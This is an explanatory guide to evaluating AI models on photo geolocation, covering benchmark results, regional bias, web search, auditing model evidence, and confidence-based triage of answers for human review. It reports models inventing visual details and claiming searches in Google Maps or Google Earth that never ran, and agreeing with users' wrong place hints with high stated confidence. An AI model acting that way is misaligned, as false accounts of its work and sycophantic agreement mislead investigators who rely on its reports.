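Bellingcat's test of October 2026 is closer to that kind of work. Postma and Ramalho used 52 photographs that nobody had published online, chose harder ones than in earlier rounds, and asked for one set of coordinates per photograph. They tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI. They also tested GeoSeer and GeoClip, the latter a model built only for geolocation. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within 1 km, and the best of them placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's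 Gemini 4 Argon did best. A few answers were missing, including four that GeoSeer declined to give.

Ten out of 52 is 19%, close to the rates in Anthropic's test. But the result is as uncertain as the one for the 52 emblems, and the photographs were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Bellingcat had run three earlier rounds of tests. In 2023, its *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* tested Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Investigative Techniques* page, both had serious drawbacks. In June 2025, Bellingcat gave 25 travel photographs to 20 models, with Google Lens, an image search tool, as a control. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens and the rest did worse. In August 2025, Google AI Mode came first and was the only model to recognise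 the Dutch town of Noordwijk in the last photograph.

Accounts differ on which OpenAI model won the June 2025 test. Postma and Ramalho name "GPT 4o-mini", a small model from 2024. Bellingcat's own article of August 2025, which GIJN reprinted, names o4-mini-high, a setting of a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. The August article is probably right, because it appeared only two months after the test and the later account seems to confuse two similar names.

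Bellingcat's four rounds of tests show a clear improvement, from chatbots with serious drawbacks to models that place about a fifth of hard photographs within 1 km. The size of the improvement can't be measured from these results because Bellingcat changed the photographs and the scoring between rounds.

### Are models better than people?

Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at geolocating outdoor photographs. Postma and Ramalho tested that claim and put "humans remain key" in their headline. The two findings mostly rest on different measures, so they conflict less than they seem to.

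Anthropic had no human results for its own photographs, so it used figures that Haas and colleagues had collected from 458 GeoGuessr matches. The median error was 151 km for players in the top division (the best 0.01%), 174 km for the next division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. Mythos Preview's 37 km is well below all of these.

However, the players were doing a different task. They could turn and move around in Street View scenes, which gave them more information than a single photograph. But they played against the clock, and the game makes each round of a match harder than the last. PIGEON had a larger error in these matches than on its own test set. Anthropic's Flickr photographs include scenes away from roads, which may be harder, and famous sights, which are easier. It is unclear whether the comparison overall favours the models or the players.

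PIGEON also shows that a model can beat top GeoGuessr players without locating most places precisely. In 2023 it already outperformed the top division and won all six games against one of the world's best professionals, yet it placed only 5.4% of its 5,000 test locations within 1 km. GeoGuessr rewards getting the right region quickly, which a model can do without finding the street.

Mao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They gave models 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup, for which they had the finalists' guesses. The better guess in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, or 207 km, but rose to 4,646 points when it could look around but not move. The comparison was still unequal because the players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up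 to 40 steps but no map. Taking the better of two guesses also raised the human average. The study did not include the two Mythos models, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about them.

Anthropic and Bellingcat would reach different conclusions about the models they tested if each used the other's standard. Bellingcat's best models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km, so their median errors were at most 25 km, far below the top players' 151 km, and they would also count as superhuman by Anthropic's standard. Mythos Preview missed by more than 1 km on 76.3% of Anthropic's photographs, so it usually failed by the standard of an investigator who needs the exact spot.

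Postma and Ramalho need the exact spot because a wrong location can lead to deaths in military use and would damage Bellingcat's reputation. Their standard is an investigator who can spend hours matching a roofline to satellite images and publishes only after finding a match. A GeoGuessr champion can't do that in a minute, and neither test measured how often a trained investigator would succeed with the same photographs and unlimited time. On the evidence so far, the best models are probably better than almost anyone at a quick first guess, but nothing in these tests supports using that guess as a finished identification.

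### Where the errors gather

A single average also hides large differences between kinds of place. On EarthWhere, a geolocation benchmark from 2025, scores were up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) notes that earlier tests had left possible geographic bias largely unexplored. Its benchmark, IMAGEO-Bench, therefore has three datasets that cover different regions and both urban and rural scenes. An analyst who works mainly on one country needs results for that country.

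PIGEON locates pictures much more accurately in cities than in the countryside. Haas and colleagues grouped their 5,000 Street View locations by population density, and PIGEON's median error was under 10 km in the densest fifth, compared with 44 km overall. Pictures of cities contain more signs and distinctive buildings. PIGEON had trained on many rural images, so a lack of rural training data probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

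PIGEON was least certain about tunnels, open water, forests, dark scenes, interiors and football stadiums. A second model from the same study, PIGEOTTO, was trained on Flickr and Wikipedia photographs. It failed to locate pictures of a buoy in the sea and a water bottle, which contain almost no clues to location. But it placed a picture of a person drinking from a red cup within 13 km. That guess could be luck, or the model could have learned something from similar pictures, and one example can't show which. Interiors therefore need their own group in a test, large enough that one lucky guess doesn't decide the result.

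Models also do better at places that other people have already photographed. PIGEOTTO's results on five public test sets give a rough idea of the effect:

| Test set | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS | 70.5 km | 14.8% | 40.9% | 91.1% |
| IM2GPS3k | 147.3 km | 11.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| YFCC26k | 333.3 km | 10.5% | 25.8% | 79.0% |
| YFCC4k | 383.0 km | 10.4% | 23.7% | 77.7% |
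| GWS15k | 415.4 km | 0.7% | 9.2% | 85.1% |

On GWS15k, 92% of the locations were at least 100 metres from any photograph in the main training collection, compared with 23% to 42% on the other four sets. PIGEOTTO still placed GWS15k images in the right part of the world, but almost never on the right street. GWS15k consists entirely of Street View images, which PIGEOTTO had not trained on, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the type of picture.

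A company's claims about its results on a public test set need care. According to The Paper, GeoSeer claims on its website that its system places 67% of the photographs in IM2GPS3k within 1 km of where they were taken. Those photographs have been public for years, so the system may have trained on them.

*90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position*, published by Clubic, reports a test by the security-software company McAfee in which two free models that run on a user's own computer identified the city and country in 87% and 91% of travel photographs. Although these results seem far better than Bellingcat's with larger models, only 102 of McAfee's photographs were unpublished, and the other 21,236 came from public image collections. If the models had failed on every unpublished photograph, their overall success rates would have fallen by less than half a percentage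 point. Travel photographs also tend to show places that many other travellers have photographed.

Anthropic repeated its test with photographs taken after the models' training data ended and found a similar spread of results. This is good evidence that the models were not just recalling particular pictures. But a new photograph of a familiar square still resembles thousands of old ones, so the check provides little evidence about places that hardly anyone photographs.

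In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues observe that researchers rarely test multimodal models on images that appear in no public dataset, which they call closed-world data. They compared nine models, including five versions of Gemini, on such images, using four ways of writing the prompt.

The choice of which photographs to leave out of a test also affects the score. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near parity with top commercial models* describes a benchmark whose developers removed both famous landmarks and pictures that can't be placed, such as close-ups of food. Removing landmarks lowers scores, while removing unplaceable pictures raises them. Anthropic describes removing only unplaceable pictures. Fact-checkers receive both kinds, so the error rate on either test will not match the one they see in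 practice.

An analyst should also include some crops and screenshots in the test, because much of the work on social media images involves them. Mao and colleagues showed 13 models only the top or bottom half of each view, and in each version of the experiment at least ten did worse. Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%.

### When a web search helps

In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, web search improved the scores of 7 out of 13 models on the championship rounds but only 4 out of 13 on the other 80 locations.

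Most of the large score changes with search came from whether the models answered at all. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, from 2,016 to 3,999 points, because it declined to answer only 4 times across both sets instead of 47. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps on searching and scored zero on all 42 championship rounds. GPT-5.5 fell from 3,815 points to 2,388. The limit of 40 steps probably made search look worse than it would in ordinary use, where a model may have more time. Opus 4.8, the strongest model, gained about 200 points on the championship rounds but lost about 170 on the others.

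The answers in The Paper's test help explain why search works on some pictures. In a photograph of a waterfront in Chile, ChatGPT identified a pier and found a 2023 government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade, green space and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist wind crosses mountains near a coast. ChatGPT could look up the pier, whereas the clouds only indicated a type of landscape.

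Readable text helps most. When a shop sign was visible, DeepSeek searched for the shop's name and followed the map link on its page, while Doubao compared the sign and shopfront with street-level images. A tester can check either method afterwards by opening the page or picture it led to.

Search is much less useful when the picture contains only hills, plants and a coastline. The fact-checkers warn that if the model's first candidate is wrong, further searches can easily turn up more material that supports it. For example, if the model picks the wrong country, a search for that country's coast will still return many pictures of coastline.

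Geo-Sleuth, the open-source tool, is designed to limit this by keeping several candidates open. It collects any text and stored data from the file, runs a reverse image search and lists possible places. It then compares the sun's position, the terrain and the skyline with map data, and matches the photograph against satellite and street-level images. Finally, a language model examines the few best candidates. Geo-Sleuth's median error was slightly larger than ChatGPT's (0.63 km against 0.39 km), but with only ten photographs, the difference may not be meaningful. The fact-checkers suspect that the tool does poorly on natural scenes because it relies so heavily on matching images.

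Analysts can test whether search helps with their own material by running the same photographs with search off and on, and comparing the results separately for photographs with and without readable text. They should use the software's log to check which searches were run, since models' answers sometimes cite map tools that the models never opened.

### Setting up a place test

The general rules for a test set (unpublished photographs, verified answers, a fixed prompt) also apply to places, but testing places requires a few more decisions. Photographs of streets, squares, shops and landscapes are enough, so there is no need to include anyone's home.

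The answer key should record where the camera was. A phone stores its own position, but the mountain or tower in the picture may be 15 km away. The prompt should specify which position to give, because a model may otherwise give the tower's coordinates instead of the camera's. The tester should also check the stored coordinates against a map, because a phone can save an old position if it has just come out of a tunnel or a building.

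A test can usefully ask for the country, region, town and street by name as well as for coordinates. The benchmark The Decoder describes marks the country, province and city separately, and also converts the model's written address into coordinates to measure how far off it is. If a model correctly answers only "Cape Town", such a conversion will pick one point in the city, perhaps 10 km from where the photograph was taken. Marking the names separately avoids penalising that answer. It also catches a guess that is only 3 km away but across a border, which matters to a fact-checker who has to say which country a picture comes from.

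Accuracy can differ greatly between levels, such as country and street. In a separate task by Mao and colleagues, the five strongest models answered 82% to 89% of country questions correctly, but only 27% to 45% of street questions. There were just 11 street questions, so each of these models got only three to five right.

Before seeing any results, the tester should decide how close a guess must be to count as correct. Otherwise, the tester can choose a limit that favours a particular model. The limit should depend on the purpose of the identification. Checking whether a flood picture comes from Thailand requires the right country, while matching a building to a satellite image may require a guess within a kilometre.

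The clearest way to report the results is a count of guesses in each distance band, with missing answers in a row of their own. Here is an invented result for 50 photographs:

| Error | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 11 |
| 1 to 25 km | 16 |
| 25 to 200 km | 8 |
| 200 to 750 km | 5 |
| More than 750 km | 6 |
| No answer | 4 |

A reader can calculate from this table that the model placed 27 of the 50 photographs within 25 km, which is 54% of all the photographs or 59% of those it answered. The table also shows the six guesses that were probably in the wrong country, which a median would not show. Separate tables for cities, countryside and interiors would be useful if the test is large enough.

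A fair test of whether the model is better than a person would give colleagues the same photographs, the same access to search and maps, and a recorded amount of time. They might spend ten minutes on each photograph and an hour on those they fail to identify at first. The tester can then compare the model's first guess with what a colleague finds in ten minutes, and with what the colleague finds in an hour when starting from the model's guess.

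## How to check the evidence a model gives

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a roadside scene as being in Ukraine. As evidence, it cited faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop that seemed to begin the name of the city of Zolotonosha, and said a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had made up the lettering and had no access to Google Maps.

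A model generates the details it gives as evidence for its answer in the same way as the rest of its text. Once it has named Ukraine, it can list things that are common there, whether or not they are in the picture.

An analyst who received that answer could not tell from the text alone that the country was right, because a wrong answer could come with equally convincing evidence. They might also have to defend the finding to an editor or a court, and anyone who looked for the letters on the bus stop would find none. Photographs can be checked like this long after publication. In 1906, the explorer Frederick Cook offered one as proof that he had climbed Denali, in Alaska. Others later matched it to a different mountain, which helped to discredit him.

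### How models' reasons compare with experts'

Talreja and colleagues tested the evidence that models give on 500 Street View scenes from GeoGuessr. They had three expert players write out their reasoning. Two rank in the top 0.01%, and the third, Radu Casapu, won the 2025 World Cup. All three covered the same 150 scenes and split the other 350, producing 800 reasoning chains. In each chain, the player lists visible details, notes where in the world each one occurs, and ends with a guess.

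The instructions called for details that a non-expert could check. A good entry describes a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap, and lists Austria and the former Yugoslavia as places where such bollards are found. "This is an Austria bollard" is a poor entry because a reader can't check it without already knowing what Austrian bollards look like.

To score a model, a judge compares its chain with an expert's chain for the same scene. Each point gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the other chain supports it:

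Precision = average score of the model's points

Recall = average score of the expert's points

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model cites four details that score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the expert cites three that score 1, 0.5 and 0 (invented figures). Precision is 37.5%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 43%. The best models in the study scored about that much:

| Who wrote the chain | F1 | Correct country |
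|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with each other | 56.7 | 90.0% to 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Four small open models | 22.4 to 29.1 | 58.4% to 69.4% |
| A language model given the place but no image | 18.1 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the country about as often as the weakest of the three experts, but their reasons matched an expert's reasons much less closely than another expert's did. Among the five commercial models, GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 score for its reasons but the lowest country accuracy. An analyst therefore can't assume that the model with the most accurate locations also gives the best evidence.

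The F1 score measures how closely a model's evidence matches an expert's, so a true detail scores zero if the expert did not mention it. An F1 of 43 therefore does not mean that 57% of the evidence was false, and even two experts agreed only to 56.7. The 13-point gap between the experts and GPT-4.1 is more informative, but part of it may come from the experts' use of a compass, which the models did not have. The scoring is also lenient in that it ignores whether a detail belongs to the region the model links it to, so "white outer lines typical of Africa" would match "white outer lines typical of the Middle East".

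For the baseline in the last row of the table, a language model received only the country and city, without the picture, and made up a chain of plausible evidence. Its precision was still 27.9%, because a list of things common in a country will include some that are in the picture. Finding a detail in the photograph therefore doesn't show that the model saw it or used it to reach its answer.

Talreja and colleagues think that this often happens when models do have the image. In the weaker chains, the conclusion came first and the points that followed served to justify it. The experts usually worked from a large region to a smaller one, keeping several countries as possibilities along the way.

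The newest model in the study dates from November 2025, and all the models received the same prompt. Newer models or better prompts might narrow the gap.

### Five kinds of bad evidence

Talreja and colleagues give examples of each kind of error they saw:

| Error | Example | True location |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Gemini 2.5 Pro took a white roadside post with an orange reflector as proof of Germany | Czechia |
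| Invented detail | Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant building as a sugar factory in Nag Hammadi, Egypt | India |
| False tool use | Qwen3-VL wrote that it had examined Google Earth and found a region of New Zealand | Australia |
| Irrelevance | Llama 3.2 noted that a blue sky with white clouds fits the climate of Victoria | Australia |
| Missed detail | The models did not mention the yellow and black stripes at the ends of a bridge | Panama |

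Misattribution is as hard to catch as the false crest, because the roadside post really is in the picture. The analyst has to find out whether Germany's neighbours use similar posts.

A model may cite a detail that is really in the image but proves little. Talreja and colleagues gave the small model Gemma 3 the same scene at two sizes. At full size, it placed the scene in North Dakota and cited power lines on poles as a common feature of rural North America. When they shrank the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, it answered Kharkiv, in Ukraine, and cited the power lines again. The lines were visible in both versions, but they can't be good evidence for both places.

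Missed details matter because experts often rely on small ones, such as distant snow poles or a faint dashed line at the edge of a road. The models mostly cited things that fill a large part of the picture. Talreja and colleagues suspect that small details disappear when a system shrinks or compresses the image. An analyst should therefore upload the original file, or crops from it, instead of a reduced copy.

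Having a second model check the evidence against the picture would save time, but when Talreja and colleagues tried it, their judge's scores agreed less with those of human graders. They had expected the check to help the judge notice invented details. Their text-only judge compared the two chains point by point, and its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores. When they added a VLM that looked at the image and marked each of the model's points true or false, the correlation fell to 0.50. On chains written by VLMs, the average difference from the human score was 12.5 points for the text-only judge and 24 points for the judge with the image.

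This comparison isn't entirely fair to the judge with the image. To save computing time, it scored whole chains at once instead of point by point, which may explain some of the drop. The human graders also scored how well two texts matched, which was the text-only judge's task. Still, the result gives an analyst no reason to trust a second VLM to check the first one's evidence.

### When the user suggests the place

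Analysts often start with a possible location, such as one from a caption or a colleague, and ask the model whether it is right. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well five models answer such questions. Each model was given street photographs, each with a claim that it was taken within 150 metres of a named place, and had to answer yes or no. The false claims named places between 150 metres and 6 kilometres away. The test used 100 photographs from 30 cities and produced 6,270 answers.

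Instead of accuracy, which can reward a model for always saying no, Zhang and Wang used a measure called d′ (d-prime), which comes from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of true claims the model accepts, and *F* is the share of false claims it accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a d′ of about 1. So does a model that accepts 50% of true claims and 16% of false ones, because it accepts fewer claims but distinguishes true from false equally well. A model that accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. Zhang and Wang treat 1 as the minimum for usable discrimination.

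| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′, false place 150–300 m away | d′, false place 3–6 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| All five pooled | 69.9% | 37.7% | 0.33 | 1.20 |

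No model could reliably distinguish the right place from one a street or two away. The published values imply that the pooled models accepted about 58% of false claims at that distance, compared with 70% of true ones. They still accepted about a quarter of false claims when the named place was 3 to 6 kilometres away.

Gemini scored high on true claims partly because it tends to say yes. It was the best of the five at telling true claims from false ones, but its figures imply that it accepted nearly 80% of the false claims in the nearest band. Opus 5 said yes much less often and rejected more than half of the true claims. A yes from Opus 5 is therefore stronger evidence than its low acceptance rate might suggest, but a no is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

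Before running the test, Zhang and Wang decided to call the result informative if d′ was below 0.5 in the nearest band and above 1.5 in the farthest. The pooled values were 0.33 and 1.20, so by their rule the result is inconclusive. They attribute this to large differences between the models, and only Opus 5 met both conditions. The verdict applies to the pooled pattern across distances, and all five models still scored below 1 in the nearest band.

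The false places were all in the same area as the photograph, so the test doesn't show that a model will accept any place suggested to it. When Zhang and Wang swapped in a picture from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims, although Haiku 4.5 accepted 18.1%. A model will probably correct an analyst who suggests the wrong continent, but it may well agree with one who suggests the wrong square in the right city. It will usually state high confidence when it does, since 83.8% of the false acceptances came with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more.

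In a second task, Zhang and Wang asked models where a photograph was taken and gave them a true but imprecise hint ("I took this photo near X"). The place in the hint was 0.5 to 6 kilometres from the true location. Without a hint, the models usually failed to get within a kilometre at 65 of the 109 sites. When the hint was up to 3 kilometres off at these sites, the typical answer was exactly as far off as the hint, which suggests that the models were often just repeating it. The prompt did not allow "unknown" as an answer, which left them few alternatives.

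Zhang and Wang tried two ways to reduce this reliance on the hint. Telling the models that the user might be wrong raised the share of answers within a kilometre by 3.9 percentage points at the easier sites, but made no clear difference at the harder ones. Making the models fill in a checklist of visible evidence (infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain) before answering had no clear effect at either group of sites. Three models completed the checklist almost every time, and none ever marked architecture "not visible". A completed checklist is therefore weak evidence that the model examined the picture more carefully, so a person has to check the details.

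### Searches that never happened

The models in the GeoRC study had no tools, so every search they reported was false. False reports are harder to detect in ordinary use because many chatbots do have web search. In the ten-photograph test by The Paper (澎湃新闻), models claimed afterwards that they had used map tools to find each location, but they may not have had full access to those tools. ChatGPT later wrote that it had not run the 3D terrain matching in Google Earth that it had claimed. Gemini's account was more guarded, stating that it could analyse only satellite images and street-view screenshots it could access, and could not move freely around a 3D globe.

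ChatGPT's admission is also model output, and if its first account of the search was unreliable, its second could be too. A model may also generate a false admission when the question implies a mistake. A better source is the tool log, the software's record of each search or page request and what came back.

A model may do more harm by falsely claiming to have used a tool than by inventing a detail, because "a map search confirmed this" suggests that someone has already checked the answer.

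### Auditing the shield photograph

To score an answer as Talreja and colleagues did, an analyst needs an expert's chain for the same picture, and usually won't have one. But the analyst can check each piece of evidence directly. Suppose the analyst asks the model for its evidence that the green shield belongs to the famous football club and that the street is in the capital. The model gives four reasons: the shield matches the club's crest, the sign shows the club's name, the hill looks like one that overlooks the capital, and street-level images confirmed the street.

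The analyst first lists the reasons the model gives and splits each into what should be visible in the picture and what that is supposed to prove. For example, "The hill looks like one that overlooks the capital" contains a claim about the picture (there is a hill) and a claim about the world (the capital has a hill like it).

Next, the analyst looks for each detail in the original file and marks it on a copy. "Can't tell" should be an allowed result. For the sign, it helps to write down only the clearly legible letters before rereading the model's version, because a suggested name is easy to see in a blur. Here, the analyst can read three letters, which would fit the club's name and many others.

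For each detail that is actually in the image, the analyst asks where else it occurs. A register of clubs may show several green shields with white birds, and many towns have a hill behind them. Common details can still narrow the answer in combination, although the shield, the hill and three letters do not rule out much. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Casapu used several details to trace a picture of a road to Galicia, in northwest Spain. A white house with a red roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to Galicia or northern Portugal. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. None of these details would have been enough alone, but each ruled out more places.

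The analyst then asks again in a new conversation, without mentioning the club, the city or the earlier answer. It also helps to ask about the sign separately, with the crest cropped out. If the model now gives different letters or reports the sign as illegible, its first reading probably came from the crest. Getting the same reading again is only mild support, because a model can repeat a mistake.

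When an analyst has to ask about a particular place, for instance because a caption names it, they can ask the same question about two or three similar places they know are wrong, each in a new conversation. If the model answers yes for those too, its yes for the place in the caption is very weak evidence that the caption is correct.

Finally, the analyst checks whether the tool log shows a search for the street-level images. If it does, the analyst opens the result and compares it with the photograph. If it doesn't, or if the software provides no log, the analyst has to disregard the claim and make the comparison personally.

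| Reason the model gave | Is it in the picture? | Does it support the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The shield matches the club's crest | There is a green shield with a white bird | Weakly, since several clubs have similar crests |
| The sign shows the club's name | Can't tell, only three letters are legible | Only if the reading is right |
| The hill looks like one that overlooks the capital | There is a hill | Hardly at all |
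| Street-level images confirmed the street | Not something the picture can show | No, the log contains no such search |

The same table works for a test set with known answers. In a hypothetical test, a model names 20 of 50 emblems correctly, but only 8 of those answers include a reason that is both real and specific to the owner. An analyst could defend those 8 using the model's evidence, but would need other evidence for the remaining 12.

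The analyst should record the shield's club and city as unsupported rather than false, because the Ukraine answer was right even though its evidence was invented. The bird, the colours and the three letters are real, and the analyst can use them to search a register of clubs.

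## How to decide which answers a person must review

Checking the four reasons behind the green-shield answer required a register of clubs, a tool log and several new conversations with the model. An analyst can do that for one photograph but not for a thousand, so some answers will be used unchecked, and the analyst has to choose which ones.

### Sorting a thousand descriptions

Suppose a model describes 1,000 photographs and names the wrong symbol or place in 150 of them. These figures, and the later ones based on them, are invented. A signal such as the model's stated confidence divides the descriptions into two groups.

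| Group | Descriptions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 36 | 6% |
| Doubtful | 400 | 114 | 28.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

A flawless reviewer who checks only the doubtful group, 40% of the descriptions, removes 76% of the errors. The remaining 36 errors are all in descriptions marked confident. Checking 400 descriptions at random would remove only about 60 errors and leave about 90, so the signal is useful. Real reviewers make mistakes, so more than 36 errors would remain in practice.

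### Measuring how well a signal sorts

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. The usual measure of a mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives the formula:

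ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Suppose the model's average stated confidence is 95% in the confident group and 80% in the doubtful one. The accuracies are 94% and 71.5%, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.085 = 0.04.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for sorting answers. If the model had stated 85% for all 1,000 descriptions, its ECE would be zero, but the analyst would have no way to pick out the doubtful ones. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, mostly without landmarks or readable text, and reported ECEs as low as 0.021 to 0.042 for naming the continent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90.5% of the continents right, so it could have had an even lower ECE, 0.005, by stating 90% every time.

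Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The split into 600 and 400 scores about 0.71.

For deciding how much to review, the most useful tool is the risk–coverage curve, which plots errors against the share of answers accepted:

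Coverage = answers accepted without review / all answers

Risk = wrong answers among those accepted / answers accepted

If the analyst ranks the 1,000 descriptions by confidence, the curve might run through these points:

| Accepted without review | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 4 | 2% |
| 400 | 40% | 16 | 4% |
| 600 | 60% | 36 | 6% |
| 800 | 80% | 78 | 9.8% |
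| 1,000 | 100% | 150 | 15% |

With a useless signal, the risk would be about 15% at every level of coverage. Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, where smaller is better. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) does this for tasks that combine images and text. But an analyst who can review only 400 descriptions needs to know the risk at 60% coverage, which may differ between two signals with the same area.

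Comparing error rates can mislead when one model declines to answer more often than another. A model that answers 60% of questions with 6% errors may be no better at detecting its mistakes than one that answers 90% with 10% errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

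The analyst can then set a limit on the risk and accept as many answers as possible within it. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies the limit to the upper end of the uncertainty range, which is safer than using the measured risk. Suppose the limit is 7%. The measured risk for the 600 confident descriptions is 6%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 4.4% to 8.2%, so accepting all 600 would exceed the limit. For the 400 most confident descriptions, the interval ends at 6.4%, which is within the limit. The paper's exact procedure is stricter, because someone who tries many thresholds may find one that meets the limit by chance. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* advises against interpreting the risk when fewer than 50 answers are accepted.

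*Look Again Before You Abstain* also accepts or rejects individual claims instead of whole descriptions. For the shield photograph, an analyst could accept the claims about the shield, the bird and the hill, and send a reviewer only those about the club, the city and what the sign says.

### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence rating. The analyst adds a line to the prompt asking for one, for example from 0 to 10.

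In *From Pixels to Places*, ten models rated their confidence in each location from 1 to 5. For GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, higher ratings generally went with better accuracy. But ratings were not comparable across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest ratings and o3 the lowest, although their median errors on street photographs were similar (4.2 km and 8.2 km). An analyst who changes models therefore needs a new threshold for human review.

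A model's stated confidence may not reflect its own description of the image. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied small Qwen3-VL models that write out their reasoning before stating a confidence. When the researchers replaced the model's description of the image with a different one, the confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases. For a version of the model that had been through calibration training, it barely changed in 82% to 90% of cases.

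They also hid parts of the reasoning from the model before it stated its confidence. Its confidence fell slightly as they hid more, then rose again when they hid everything. Expressions of doubt made little difference either. The untrained model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck" in 22.5% of its reasoning chains, but in 78.5% of cases its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 from just before the remark to just after. In one example, it corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

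Stated confidence can still be useful, because a model may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right, and a number based on that would separate easy pictures from hard ones. It would help much less with a village crest that resembles a famous one, because the picture looks like an easy case. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematical images, so the result may not hold for larger models or for photographs. But the geolocation study by Zhang and Wang is consistent with it, since the models were usually very confident when they accepted a false place claim.

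*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence for what it saw and another for its reasoning, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

If a model gave a confidence of 0.9 for seeing a green shield with a white bird and 0.3 for inferring the club, the combined figure would be 0.45. The two separate numbers are more useful for choosing what to review, because the second belongs to the claim that needs checking. However, the calibrated model in Yang and colleagues' experiments was trained with this method, so asking a model without that training for two numbers does not ensure that either depends on what the model wrote.

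### Token probabilities

Some providers let users see the probability that a model gave to each token in its answer. If the tokens of a club's name have probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.98, the probability of the whole name is their product, about 0.49. Nearly all the doubt is in the first token, where the model chose between clubs. The product can be lower than the total probability the model gave to that club, because the model may divide that probability between two spellings of the name.

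Another method is to read the probabilities of the confidence digits. Yang and colleagues calculate an expected confidence from them:

μ = Σ (*c*/10) × *P*(*c*), for *c* from 0 to 10

If a model gives a probability of 60% to the digit 9, 30% to 8 and 10% to 3, it will probably write 9, but its expected confidence is 0.81. Expected confidence gives a finer scale than the written digit, which helps when a model writes 9 for almost everything. It doesn't solve the problem with stated confidence, though. Yang and colleagues used these digit probabilities and still found that confidence changed little around expressions of doubt.

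There seem to be no good measurements of how well the probability a model assigns to an emblem's name predicts an error. The HoloGeo masking experiment is a reason for caution, because it showed that a misleading landmark can raise the probability of the wrong place. A high probability may therefore mean only that the picture strongly resembles something famous.

### Asking the same model again

An analyst can ask a model the same question five times, each in a new conversation, and count how often the most common answer appears. If the model names three different clubs in five runs, at least two of those names are wrong, and a person should look at the photograph.

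Agreement across runs is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. A model with a 90% chance of giving the famous lookalike's name on each run will give it in all five runs 59% of the time. There seems to be no published test of how well agreement across runs predicts VLM errors on symbols or places, so an analyst would have to measure this on a private test set.

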